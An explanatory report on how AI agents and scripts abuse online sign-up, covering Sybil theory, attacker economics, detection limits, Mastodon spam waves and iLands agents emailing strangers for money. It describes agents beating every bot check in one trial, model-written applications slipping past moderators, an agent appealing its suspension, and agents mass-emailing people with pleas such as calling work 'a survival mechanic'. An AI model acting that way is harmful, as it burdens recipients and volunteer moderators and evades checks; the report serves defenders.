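# Automated agent swarms and online sign-up: spam, abuse and the countermeasures

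## How online services check new accounts, and what AI agents change

Most online services, including forums, shops and mail providers, let strangers open accounts, usually for free. Applicants fill in a form and then pass one or more sign-up checks, the tests a service applies before it grants or activates an account. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses each action, such as clicking, typing or sending a message, based on what is on the page. Many sign-up checks assume that people can read a page, fetch an email and explain why they want to join, and that programs mostly can't. Agents weaken this assumption because they can now do all of these things, and one operator can run many agents at once.

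Services limit how many accounts each person can open because a free account normally comes with something they can give only once per person, such as a trial month, a vote or a daily quota of messages. Bans also depend on this limit, since losing one account does little to a spammer who has forty more. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Jin-Hee Lee reports a typical complaint from a customer of Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites and sells them protection against bots and fraud. The customer had 1,000 new users in a month, but more than half were fake identities that took a free trial and disappeared.

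### One party posing as many

Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The standard analysis is *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers with no prior information about each other share storage or computation. Giving the same job to several machines protects such a network, but not if they are really one machine using several names.

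If nobody trusted can vouch for two strangers, the only direct way for a participant to tell that they are separate parties is to set a task that one party could not manage alone, such as a heavy computation with a time limit. Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If a puzzle has to be light enough for an old phone, a machine with a thousand times the phone's power can pass as a thousand participants. Everybody also has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can pass, free the resources, and pass again under a new name, repeatedly. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help much either, because if admission requires q vouchers, an attacker who holds q memberships can admit any number of false members.

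Douceur concludes that a large system needs a central authority to keep identities distinct, though that authority may be hidden. For example, a system that identifies its members by network address relies on the organizations that assign those addresses, whether or not its designers realized it.

A website is a central party and can set its own rules, but it knows no more about an unfamiliar visitor than Douceur's participant does. Its visitors also arrive one at a time over months, and in that case false identities have no upper limit. A check that demands only a brief effort can therefore add work to each sign-up, but it can't cap the number of accounts one person creates. To set a cap, the service needs an organization, such as a telephone company or passport office, that already keeps count of people or of something scarce they hold.

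### A typical sign-up

Few services use every available check, but a fairly strict forum might start with a form that asks for a name, a password and an email address. It also looks up the network address of the request, and slows or refuses addresses that have a bad record or have already opened several accounts that day. It then emails a link that the applicant must click. This shows only that the applicant can read mail at that address, so some services also reject disposable addresses, which people create for brief use. Next, the applicant faces a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some versions show a puzzle, and others score the visitor's browser in the background.

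A stricter service sends a code by text message, on the assumption that phone numbers cost money and most people have only one or two. A moderator may also read a short statement from the applicant before approving or rejecting the account. Unlike most other checks, manual approval leaves much of the work to the service's staff or volunteers.

In light of Douceur's argument, the phone code and the address limit differ a good deal from the CAPTCHA and the written statement. The first two rely on an outside authority to keep count of something scarce. The other two test effort and ability, so a capable program gains most against them.

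### The attacker's arithmetic

Whether anyone bothers to attack a sign-up page depends on money. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), studied the firms that sell CAPTCHA solutions, some by software and some by paid human labour, and argued for judging the CAPTCHA in purely economic terms, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of whatever it protects. The same comparison works for a whole sign-up. Suppose that an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and yields an account worth v. Abuse pays when

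p × v > c

or, since an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, when v exceeds c/p. Take an account worth 10 cents to a spammer, with attempts at 1 cent each. If one attempt in five succeeds, an account costs 5 cents and the spammer makes money. If only one in twenty succeeds, an account costs 20 cents and the spammer should go elsewhere, even though the check still lets 5% of attempts through. A check can therefore be well worth having long after somebody has shown how to beat it.

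Overheads make it harder for attackers to profit. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) treats such abuse as a business that has to pay both for accounts and for the means of turning them into cash: merchant registrations, bank cards and people who will move money. Each of these needs its own investment and gets no cheaper in bulk. To cover overheads of F, the attacker needs enough successful accounts, n, that n × (v − c/p) is greater than F. In practice, n may run to thousands or tens of thousands. Running that many accounts takes automation, which leaves similar traces on all of them. A service that notices the similarity early can make the whole campaign lose money, even though each account would have been profitable on its own.

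The main effect of agents is to raise p, the chance that a sign-up attempt succeeds. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary browser scripts got stuck on challenges their programmers had not planned for. Two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the trial when they ran the Sonnet 4.5 model. In the example above, even if using an agent raises the cost of each attempt from 1 cent to 3, a success rate of one half brings the cost of an account down to 6 cents, which makes spamming profitable again.

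Agents lower c in some ways and raise it in others. The operator no longer has to pay a programmer to repair the script whenever the page changes, or people to write the applications, but does have to pay for the computing time a model uses at every step. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that the attacker can reduce this cost by using a model to pass the check and plain scripts for everything afterwards. If the check costs m and the account then performs k actions, the check adds only m/k to the cost of each action. Repeating the check more often would raise that cost again, but it would also inconvenience everyone else who has to complete it.

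*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for small jobs, and found eight postings seeking accounts on other services in bulk. The pay was $12 to $15 for creating a US Gmail account with a Google Voice number, and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Eight postings are too few to establish typical prices, but they suggest that anything tied to a phone number, a bank or a legal identity stays expensive even when software handles the rest.

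The service largely controls v. It can withhold trial credit for a week or cap the messages that a new account may send, and every such limit makes a false account worth less. Agents raise v to some extent, since an account with a month of passable posts may survive longer and sell for more than one that repeats an advertisement.

Weak checks also reduce how often a service has to use stronger measures that annoy real users, because they stop some programs first. Motoyama and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), described the CAPTCHA as "a low-impact mechanism that adds friction to the attacker's business model". They also expected CAPTCHAs to become less efficient over time.

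### Scripted bots, agents and swarms

A scripted bot repeats a fixed sequence of steps and fails when the page changes. An agent follows an instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. A swarm is many agents acting on the same services at once, whether one operator directs them or they just run on the same platform. A service can't see how the software works or who controls it, so it has to guess both from its logs.

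A web server's log typically records the time of a request, the page, the network address and the user-agent string, which describes the visitor's software. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that these records are of little help in identifying AI agents. Many agents drive an ordinary Chromium browser, so their user-agent strings look like those of other visitors, and some run on the user's own computer and share its home network address. Scripted bots can also drive real browsers, and Fayolle and colleagues note that most agents consist of a language model on top of the same automation tools that scripts use. An operator who uses a model to pass the sign-up check and then switches to scripts will leave both kinds of activity under one account.

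The name a visitor gives, as recorded in a site's log, is very weak evidence of what the visitor is. The bot-protection company DataDome reports in *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) that 80% of AI agents do not identify themselves properly. When the company sent visitors under a false ChatGPT-style name to roughly 700,000 sites, 79.7% of the sites let them in unchallenged.

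Swarms are harder still, because a site can't directly see how many people are behind its traffic. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that became fully available in September 2026, runs on a rented machine in the cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A thousand Muse users who each want a restaurant table can therefore look like one operator running a thousand programs. Sites can just as easily make the opposite error when traffic comes through residential proxies, which are relays that make it appear to come from household internet connections. One operator using these relays can look like a thousand households, and Fayolle and colleagues saw traffic from two commercial agent services arrive through them.

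Services that record how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, as well as keeping a log, can detect agents better, at least for now. Agents built on language models vary their decisions but carry them out mechanically, a pattern that *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes in agents on phones. To test this, Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write forum posts on a decoy website. Several agents pasted whole blocks of text or filled fields without typing. Others pressed keys a few milliseconds apart, far faster and more evenly than any student. A classifier that used the typing, scrolling and mouse data made almost no mistakes. In a comparison, it detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's product detected one.

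This is encouraging for defenders, but the test was easy. The students all came from one university, and the agents were mostly off-the-shelf products whose developers had no particular reason to make them imitate human typing. The classifier also recognises only that a user is software, while a service needs to know whether that software is authorised. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an authorised assistant that checks its user's order and at first resembles a bot trying to break into the account.

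### How much of the traffic is automated

Most published figures come from companies that sell bot protection. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report 2026*, which Pogorelec summarises, covers more than 75,000 customer sites from July 2025 to June 2026. Bots and AI agents produced about 26.5% of all requests, and monthly AI traffic to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026.

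Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, lists several limitations of these numbers. Nobody has audited them independently. They cover sites that pay for bot filtering and so may attract more attacks than most, and they count attempts, including those DataDome blocked. On the other hand, about 60% of the customers also use another company's basic filter, which removes some bots before DataDome can count them. Cloudflare, which measures at the outer edge of its network, attributed 57.4% of web page requests to bots in one week of June 2026.

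The label "AI agent" can also mislead, because DataDome's figures for it include crawlers that collect text for training or search, which have no reason to open an account. According to Pogorelec, two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of the nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026. Agent-controlled browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, a tiny share but nearly five times the August figure. In the sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests reached sensitive pages such as login, payment and account creation, and most of those went to forms.

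Fake sign-ups can be a tiny share of web traffic but a large share of registration attempts. According to Rijo, fake account creation made up 0.6% or less of DataDome's malicious bot traffic, which was 15.42% of total traffic, so it accounted for less than one request in a thousand. Okta's *Customer Identity Trends Report 2025* (2025) classed an average of 46% of registration attempts in 2024 as attacks. Okta sells login and identity software, and the figure comes from its Auth0 platform. Both figures can be right because a person may load hundreds of pages but register once, while scrapers request pages all day. Okta's figure is more useful for understanding who is opening accounts, though it depends on what Okta's own detector classified as an attack.

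### Why the share of abuse matters so much

The fraudulent share of sign-ups varies widely. Okta's *The State of Secure Identity Report 2023* (2024) put it at 13.9% for the first half of 2023, and at 28.8% in financial services. During one long attack on retailers in 2024, Okta saw 120 fraudulent sign-ups for every genuine one. This matters because a detector that works very well at one share can be nearly useless at another.

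A detector might catch 95% of abusive accounts and wrongly flag 1% of real people (false positives). On a service with 10,000 sign-ups a day, if 5% are abusive, it stops 475 of the 500 abusive accounts and 95 of the 9,500 real people. If only 0.5% are abusive, it stops about 48 abusive accounts and about 100 real people.

| Share of sign-ups that are abusive | Abusive accounts stopped | Real people stopped | Chance that a stopped account is abusive |
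|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,370 | 54 | 99% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | about 48 | about 100 | 32% |

The detector is the same in every row. Once abuse falls below roughly 1% of sign-ups, it turns away more real applicants than abusers. If agents behave more like people, the operator must either accept a lower catch rate or tighten the detector and flag more real applicants. At 0.5% abuse, tripling the false positive rate to 3% would turn away about 300 people a day to catch at most 50 abusive accounts.

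A small service is often in the bottom row. With 20 sign-ups a day and 0.5% abuse, it would get one abusive account every ten days, and this detector would reject a real person every five. With so few cases, the service would need months to notice the problem. It therefore probably shouldn't let a detector refuse anyone outright in quiet times. A moderator could easily write to each flagged applicant and ask, because the detector would flag only one every three or four days, whereas the service with 10,000 sign-ups would have to write to nearly 150 people every day.

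When an attack reverses the usual ratio and brings 120 false sign-ups for every real one, nearly everything the detector flags is abusive, so automatic refusal does little harm. Moderators can be overwhelmed, however, because a few thousand applications can arrive overnight. It makes sense for a small service to keep a strict check ready and switch it on only during an attack.

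## Waves of automated sign-ups on Mastodon servers, 2023 to 2026

Mastodon is free software for running a social network much like Twitter. The network consists of thousands of independent servers, most of them run by volunteers, and each keeps its own accounts and sets its own rules. Servers exchange posts, so a member of one can follow and message people on any other. Together with servers that use compatible software, such as Misskey, they form a network known as the fediverse. The largest server, mastodon.social, is run by the Mastodon organization and had about 3.4 million accounts in August 2026, according to mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026), though only about 266,000 had been active in the previous month. Many other servers have a few hundred members or fewer.

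A spammer who wants to reach people across the network needs accounts on only one server, and will naturally pick one that is easy to join. In an appeal to administrators, Grow Your Own Services complained that each server with instant sign-up causes problems for hundreds of others, which all have to block its spammers. The others can also block the whole server, or "limit" it, which hides its members from anyone who doesn't already follow them, but both measures harm its genuine members too.

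### Scripts in 2023 and 2024

The first big wave began at mastodon.social on 4 May 2023. Anyone could open an account there by confirming an email address. Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023) explains that this was little protection because the spammers had tools that registered accounts by the hundred using free addresses from the big mail providers. Renaud Chaput, a programmer working for Mastodon, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2023) that registrations had jumped from about three a minute to 900 a minute. They came from more than 1,500 network addresses at 400 providers. The new accounts followed popular users, then sent private messages to those users' followers promising credit on a cryptocurrency trading site.

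Chaput briefly closed registration, and soon afterwards somebody flooded the servers with 200,000 to 400,000 requests a second for three hours. The spam died down after Mastodon added a CAPTCHA. Other servers had meanwhile been protecting themselves. *Crypto Spam Attacks on Fediverse* (2023) records that one of them, Hachyderm, limited mastodon.social and then mastodon.world, another large server, before it became clear that the spammers were targeting more servers.

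A programmer who admitted writing the spam software told Krebs on Security that it had earned more than $2,000 from roughly 100,000 private messages, or about 2 cents each. At that rate, an account that sends 20 messages before a moderator removes it brings in 40 cents, so even a small extra cost per account would cut into the profit. The programmer also complained that the business had lost time and money to new puzzles on Twitter. The software was an ordinary script, and most of its traffic passed through residential proxies.

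The next spam campaign began on 16 February 2024 and lasted almost a week, according to Sunny Garden (2024). The attackers appeared to be Japanese youths who had fallen out with another group on the chat service Discord, and they seem to have wanted to stir up trouble rather than make money. They used scripts to open accounts on small servers with open registration, many of which were unmonitored and some abandoned. TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks* reports that Mastodon's chief executive, Eugen Rochko, urged administrators to approve sign-ups by hand and block disposable email addresses. Mastodon also changed its software so that new servers start with registration closed, and servers close registration automatically if no moderator has been active for a week.

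Apparently the same script returned in October 2024, this time mostly through Misskey servers. Administrators organized their response through IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) compares this response with the one in February, when much of the effort went into blocking the growing number of servers that were sending spam. To share blocking information widely, administrators would have had to reach up to 30,000 servers and other services without also showing the spammers what to change. In October, they noticed that fewer than a hundred servers were sending the spam, so they wrote to those servers instead, in English, Japanese and Chinese. After 24 hours, only ten were still sending it. Complaints to web hosts cut that to six, which nobody seemed to be running, and IFTAS put these on a shared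 blocklist. Almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours.

### Plausible applications in 2025

Manual approval had worked against scripts partly because their applications were so poor. Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators* (July 2025) reported that most bots used to look like bots, but more and more of them now gave "plausible reasons to join". The moderators suspected that more than a few of these applications were written by AI text generators and had enough text to confirm some cases, though they noted that simple scripting could produce the same result.

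That month Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a server of about 600 members for queer people interested in leather and kink, described a harder case. The server asks applicants to write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the subject. In almost six years, this had kept out all but a handful of spam accounts. Then an applicant named specific interests and wrote about consent the way members do. Kingsbury thought the application sounded slightly machine-written, but so did some from real people, so Kingsbury approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a market research report on graphene batteries.

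Other administrators had seen accounts with the same name, each with an application tailored to the server. On a server with seven users, the applicant claimed to love experimental art and unconventional digital spaces. On another, with a nihilist theme, the applicant claimed to be drawn to irony and existential reflection, and the moderators rejected the application. Kingsbury strongly suspected that a language model had examined each server and written an application to match. A person could have done this, but probably not at a profit, because these servers reach so few people.

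This is good evidence that the text was written by AI, but weaker evidence that an agent submitted it. A script can copy a server's description, send it to a language model and paste the reply into the form, using the model only to write the text. Whether a script or an agent sent the application makes little difference to the moderator reading it.

The campaign was also careless, since all the accounts used the same name and linked to the same company, so administrators who compared notes could see the connection. Kingsbury expected later spammers to fix such mistakes easily. Cruder methods also continued. In December 2025, IFTAS's *Advertorials and Auto Boosting Account Creation* (2025) warned of an advertising network that reposted its customers' articles from bulk accounts, which it may have been creating with an automation tool called Mastodon Account Creator.

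### The "Boom Protocol" wave of September 2026

At the end of August 2026, Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups on the server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks, and attributed the rise to "AI bots". Szell gave no daily totals, so the rise could have been from two attempts a day to 22 or from 200 to 2,200. The server added a rule that only humans may join, which Szell did not expect the bots to follow.

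Less than two weeks later, on 11 September, IFTAS opened a page for administrators seeing bulk registrations connected to the name "BoomProtocolProbe". Many of the new accounts had usernames made up of "bp" followed by random-looking characters. Szell's post doesn't mention "BoomProtocolProbe", so it is unclear whether the rise at datasci.social was part of the same wave.

IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) reproduces a post from an administrator whose first response to the wave was to hold any sign-up with "bp" in the name for approval. After rejecting dozens of these by hand, the administrator set up a Cloudflare rule to block requests from a common programming library to the part of the server that connects outside apps. The rule blocked 59 attempts to open accounts in about eight hours.

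That is about seven an hour, compared with 54,000 an hour at the peak on mastodon.social in 2023. A server can easily handle seven an hour, but a volunteer who has to reject each one by hand will soon tire of it. The figure comes from one server and counts only what one rule caught. Nobody has published a total for the whole network.

The attacker changed methods several times within days, and IFTAS warned that each countermeasure was quickly defeated. Because the attacker might be reading public posts, IFTAS asked administrators to share details only in private groups and by email. One administrator announced a fix that took about two minutes to install, but would describe it only by private message.

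Keeping a filter secret makes sense when it depends on something the attacker can easily change, such as a username. But secrecy also leaves out people who run a server alone and don't belong to any private group, and their servers may well be the worst guarded. By 24 September, though, the Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026) was linking in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* to a public script that automatically rejected the "bp" names.

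Spiegel also quotes a notice from Mastodon's engineers, who said that stopping the wave would probably take deep changes to the sign-up process and might break sign-up in existing apps. On 26 November Mastodon (2026) announced such a change for version 5.0, which phases out an interface that let apps create accounts directly. Apps will instead send new users through the server's authorization process. According to Mastodon, few apps had ever used the old interface, "but it was abused in recent attacks". Mastodon doesn't name Boom Protocol in the announcement, though the timing and the earlier notice make a connection likely.

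### Script or agent?

IFTAS lists the Boom Protocol wave on its home page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", but gives no evidence for the label. Most of the published details suggest an ordinary script. The usernames followed a fixed pattern, although a language model could easily have invented convincing ones. The requests that the Cloudflare rule caught came from a programming library, whereas an agent that fills in forms would normally use a browser. If Mastodon's announcement refers to this wave, the attacker also used an interface made for programs.

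The best argument that AI was behind the attack is how quickly it adapted, though a person could also have made the changes. A script can't rewrite itself when a filter stops it, so somebody or something was watching the results and adjusting the attack. The flood of requests against Mastodon's servers in May 2023 also changed several times in three hours, and nobody suggested that AI was behind it.

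A third possibility is that an AI coding agent wrote the script and repaired it after each block. The server's logs would look the same as if a person had maintained the script. This would fit both the mechanical requests and the fast changes, and coding agents in 2026 are certainly able to do it, but there is no direct evidence that one did. IFTAS may know more than it has published, since it asked administrators to share details privately. The public evidence indicates that a script created the accounts, but not whether AI wrote or maintained it.

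Some agents do join Mastodon servers. On 16 September, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, published an email from a new account holder who claimed to be an AI agent. The sender said it had signed up before reading the server's policy, which charges agents a $100 fee and requires a named human owner, and asked for the account to be deleted. The email is the only evidence that the sender was an agent. A single account that identifies itself as an agent has little in common with the Boom Protocol registrations.

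Neither IFTAS nor Mastodon has said who was behind the wave or what the accounts were for. One guess, based on the word "probe" in the name, is that someone was testing servers' defences. *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), which IFTAS published on 5 December, does blame a Russian state-sponsored group for a separate campaign of account creation that IFTAS had been tracking for more than a year. It lists that campaign and the Boom Protocol wave as different issues, and nothing published connects the two.

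### What manual approval costs

Manual approval still seems to keep most spam accounts from posting. In mid-September 2026, @proprietor (2026), a moderator of a server that approves every new member, said the server had escaped a wave of sign-up spam that was affecting others. This is one moderator's impression and may not refer to Boom Protocol, but it fits with Kingsbury's almost six quiet years.

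Bots can still apply to servers that require approval. Spiegel describes some servers where spam applications bury the genuine ones in the queue. If a server gets 20 applications a day and a moderator spends two minutes on each, reviewing them takes 40 minutes. If applications rise elevenfold, as they did at datasci.social, it takes more than seven hours. An attacker can therefore effectively close a server to newcomers without getting any accounts approved.

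Most moderators are unpaid. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) reported an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users. In IFTAS's next survey, which covered more than 400 servers with about a third of all fediverse accounts, moderators' main challenges were automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents. Hof (2026) writes in *Fediverse Report* that, in the same survey, 58% of servers with more than ten accounts had all-volunteer moderation teams, and 65% of the servers that reported their finances ran at a loss. Over the previous year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout because of their work for the community, and another 14% had burned out. Dealing with spam is only part of that work, but it leaves volunteers less time for the rest.

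Better-written spam also makes each application harder to judge. Kingsbury sees no reliable way to refuse applications like the one about leather without also refusing real people. Wrongly refusing someone can cut them off from a small community, and people who are closeted or isolated may have nowhere similar to go. Kingsbury thought such forums might become untenable, perhaps within five or ten years.

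Mastodon's software makes mistakes hard to correct. Hachyderm's moderators explain that they can't message an applicant through Mastodon while the application is pending, and that a rejection is final. When in doubt, they sometimes approve the account and immediately freeze it, because the applicant can appeal against a freeze, though this must look odd to a real applicant. They sometimes send an email instead, but an email address proves little about who the applicant is, because new addresses are easy to create and many honest people use a different one for every service. If the applicant claims to have an account on another server, the moderators message that account and wait for a reply.

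### Invitations and vouching

Some servers don't accept applications from strangers. Spiegel keeps registration closed on a personal server and notes that other servers accept new members only by invitation. Hachyderm has a milder policy. Applicants can name a member willing to vouch for them, and the moderators then check with that member.

Douceur pointed out that an attacker who already has enough accounts can vouch for more. A small server can reduce this risk by recording who invited whom, so that moderators who find one spam account can check the others invited by the same member. Vouching still puts people who don't know any members at a disadvantage. Kingsbury raised this objection to stricter schemes that require meeting a moderator in person, because they would shut out some of the people who most need the community.

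### Shared defences

Administrators found the link between the 2025 applications by comparing them across servers, and several newer tools try to automate this comparison. One of them, Fediponics, scores every new sign-up and shares warning signs between servers, according to Downes (2026). During the Boom Protocol wave, its test users could automatically suspend accounts by keyword.

An early version seems to have been the tool discussed in FediForum's *Stefan’s Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026), the notes of a session at a fediverse conference in April. Toot.wales had been testing the tool. Welsh usernames can contain long runs of letters that look like consonants to an English reader, and a filter designed for English could easily mistake them for random letters. Administrators can therefore do a dry run, which lists the accounts the tool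 would flag, and then turn individual signals down or off. This seems a sensible precaution for any automatic filter, particularly on a server whose members differ from those its designers had in mind.

Fediponics also promised to publish its scoring code. Spammers could read the code too, but not the keywords and settings each server chooses. When Downes looked in October, the public code page seemed to have disappeared. There is demand for this kind of service: 60% of respondents to IFTAS's 2026 survey wanted to hand over bot and spam defence to a shared provider.

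Shared blocklists work best against servers that nobody is running, like the six in October 2024, because blocking them does little harm to other users. Few administrators would want to block mastodon.social and lose touch with hundreds of thousands of active users. Blocklists also can't help when spammers register directly on an administrator's own server, as happened with the Boom Protocol accounts.

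Closing unattended servers automatically removes some of the easiest targets without affecting well-run servers. IFTAS thinks it probably helped in October 2024, but the change applied only to Mastodon's software, and most of that month's spam came from Misskey servers. In November 2026, the Russian campaign also began to register accounts outside Mastodon, on open and possibly unmonitored servers that use the AT Protocol, the system behind Bluesky. IFTAS believes that these accounts are meant to influence what language models learn by spreading thousands of copies of the same posts, which would make even servers without human readers useful to the campaign.

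In October 2026 spammers took over existing accounts instead of creating new ones. IFTAS's *"share.google" Spam* (2026) describes hijacked accounts that sent links to 30 or 40 people at a time. One administrator, who suspected stolen passwords, had suspended hundreds of these accounts in 48 hours. Sign-up checks cannot stop such attacks, because the owners joined honestly, perhaps years before. Hijackers also hit the TechHub server that month, and Hof notes that its administrators could not simply ban every account that sent spam, because the accounts belonged to real members.

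## The iLands agents and their unsolicited email

In August and September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands bothered people with unsolicited email. Each agent needed little more than an email address, whereas the spammers on Mastodon had needed accounts in bulk on other people's servers. The startup PawLogic launched the iLands app in late July. A user creates an agent with a name, a personality and a lasting memory, and the agent then acts largely on its own. It posts, talks to other agents, makes songs or stories, and looks for paid work.

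PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that agents spend tokens, the platform's own currency, to think, communicate and use tools. An agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its records and property. Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Tedium, shared a post in which PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, valued 1,000 tokens at about $1 of computing. New agents get 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts two to six weeks. After that, an agent must earn or receive more.

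### How paying its own way turns an agent into a spammer

The market for agents' work on the platform itself seems small. Codega (2026) points out in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* that users who can create an agent for any task have little reason to pay for someone else's. People outside the platform have money, and the agents can reach them. Kgomo reports in *When the Senders Are Machines* that, according to iLands's documentation, agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people, if their settings allow it.

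An iLands agent can find a prospect from a single forum comment. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes mentioning a database program, DB Pro, in a thread with more than a thousand comments. Less than two weeks later, an iLands agent called Razzlo had found the comment, the program's website and Jay's email address, and emailed to offer research on competitors for $20. Jay found no fault with the targeting. A human marketer would have needed at least a few minutes to write such an email, which used to limit how many anyone sent, but an agent can start on the next one immediately.

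Tang's figures allow a rough estimate of how many sales an agent needs to break even. If it spends its whole average daily budget of 23 cents on five emails, each costs just under 5 cents. At $20 a sale, it breaks even if about one email in 430 leads to a sale. A freelancer who spends ten minutes on each email, and whose time is worth $30 an hour, needs a sale from one in four, though neither calculation counts the recipients' time.

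PawLogic also says that agents turn methods that worked into reusable skills, so an agent that has once made money from a cold email will probably send more. An agent that has failed may also send more, since it still needs the money and another attempt costs almost nothing.

Finally, agents tend to pick the same people. Many run on the same models and search the same web, so they are likely to produce similar lists when asked "who might pay an AI to write about AI?" The security writer Bruce Schneier suspected something like this after getting two emails from AI agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), he guesses that the models' training text presents him as someone to write to about random security problems. One of the emails came from an agent with no stated link to iLands, whose operator had given it $4.75 and 24 hours to make $10. The operator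 had also set it three rules, about identity, forgery and claiming to be human, but none limited how many strangers it could contact.

Agents may send unsolicited email for reasons other than running costs. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, an experiment by the nonprofit Sage, sent the programmer Rob Pike a thank-you note that wasn't selling anything. Willison reports that Pike did not appreciate it. An open-ended goal and an email account may be enough for agents to send such messages.

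### What arrived, and where

In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) found that the agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics, among others. One offered to check an article for $20. Another claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and offered to describe what it saw for a fee. A third asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is. Three more emails arrived during the few hours Koebler spent writing the report. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had already documented the same spam.

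Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen emails in three days, offering research for about $25. Smith, a freelancer who does that kind of research for a living, found the offers insulting. Futurism's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports more than a dozen over six weeks. One came from "Yun", whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me", which was an exaggeration because dormancy is reversible. In the post that Smith shared, Tang also said that only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant.

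Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, seems to have been the worst affected. Sebo first noticed the emails on 9 September and told 404 Media that about 40 had arrived in a week. Nearly all opened with a reference to Sebo's research. Some contained only questions, but most were requests for donations or paid work.

These are recipients' estimates, and only iLands could know the total. One of its own agents, favour_ilands, pointed out in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* that Tedium's article gives different counts in different places, from half a dozen emails in two days to over a dozen in three. Both counts could be right if the emails were arriving at an increasing rate.

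There is less evidence that the agents also pestered social networks. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that Mastodon administrators blocked automated sign-ups and then received personal pleas to let the agents in. One bot tried to register 19 times. The site doesn't name the administrators. On 7 September, jaz, the administrator of toot.wales, complained in a post that an AI agent had appealed against its suspension, arguing that it had broken no rule, and had also emailed the server's help line. But the post doesn't mention iLands.

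iLands agents certainly do appear on services built for people. The one that checked Tedium's numbers published its findings on dev.to, a blogging site for programmers. By 23 October, according to iLands, 5,210 of its 77,508 active agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X through a connected account. Whether the agents or their owners opened these accounts is unclear.

### "No platform directive"

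Tang apologized to Sebo on X, but said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". The claim that there was no platform directive is probably true. SecurityLab says that iLands displayed more than 70,000 active agents by mid-September. If each sender wrote once, 40 emails in a week would take only one agent in every 1,750, and 40 agents looking for someone interested in AI minds could plausibly have found the same professor independently.

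The public log of an agent called Valdris also looks more like a record of improvisation than of a campaign. On 11 September, Valdris emailed Rascal, the tabletop games site Codega writes for, to promote a short Dungeons & Dragons adventure. The next day it read another site's guidelines, saw that they ruled out AI-generated work, and did not email that site. It then looked up contact details for three more outlets. Anyone running a central mailing would be unlikely to have checked the guidelines.

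"Human orchestration" is harder to rule out. Codega thinks Valdris's owner, a user called Maltrix, probably told the agent to make something and market it. If many owners did the same, people ordered much of the emailing, though without coordinating. The published statement gives no details of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered owners' instructions.

PawLogic created the conditions for the unsolicited emails by putting a price on every action, giving agents email and letting them write to strangers. It could also set rules for all of them, since its launch announcement mentions a daily limit on token transfers between agents. Tang seems to accept some responsibility in the apology, as favour_ilands quotes it: "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox."

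### A thousand polite agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each send five emails a day. Every email is relevant and labeled as AI-written, and the agents promise not to follow up. They all use the same 20,000 public addresses, so the average person receives only one email every four days.

But the agents won't choose recipients evenly. If each agent sends one of its five daily emails to somebody on a shortlist of 50 people who write about AI, those 50 get 20 emails a day each. Everyone else gets about one every five days and may not notice a problem. No agent has misbehaved by its own standards, and none can see what the other 999 are sending.

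Tang told Sebo that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing rate limits, "cross-agent deduplication" (stopping several agents from writing to the same person) and "stop-contact controls". In the example, the first two of the measures under review perform very differently:

| Rule | Weekly emails to each person on the shortlist |
|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| One email a day per agent, if agents cut back evenly | 28 |
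| One email a day per agent, if agents keep their best prospects | 140 |
| One email a week per recipient from the whole platform | 1 |

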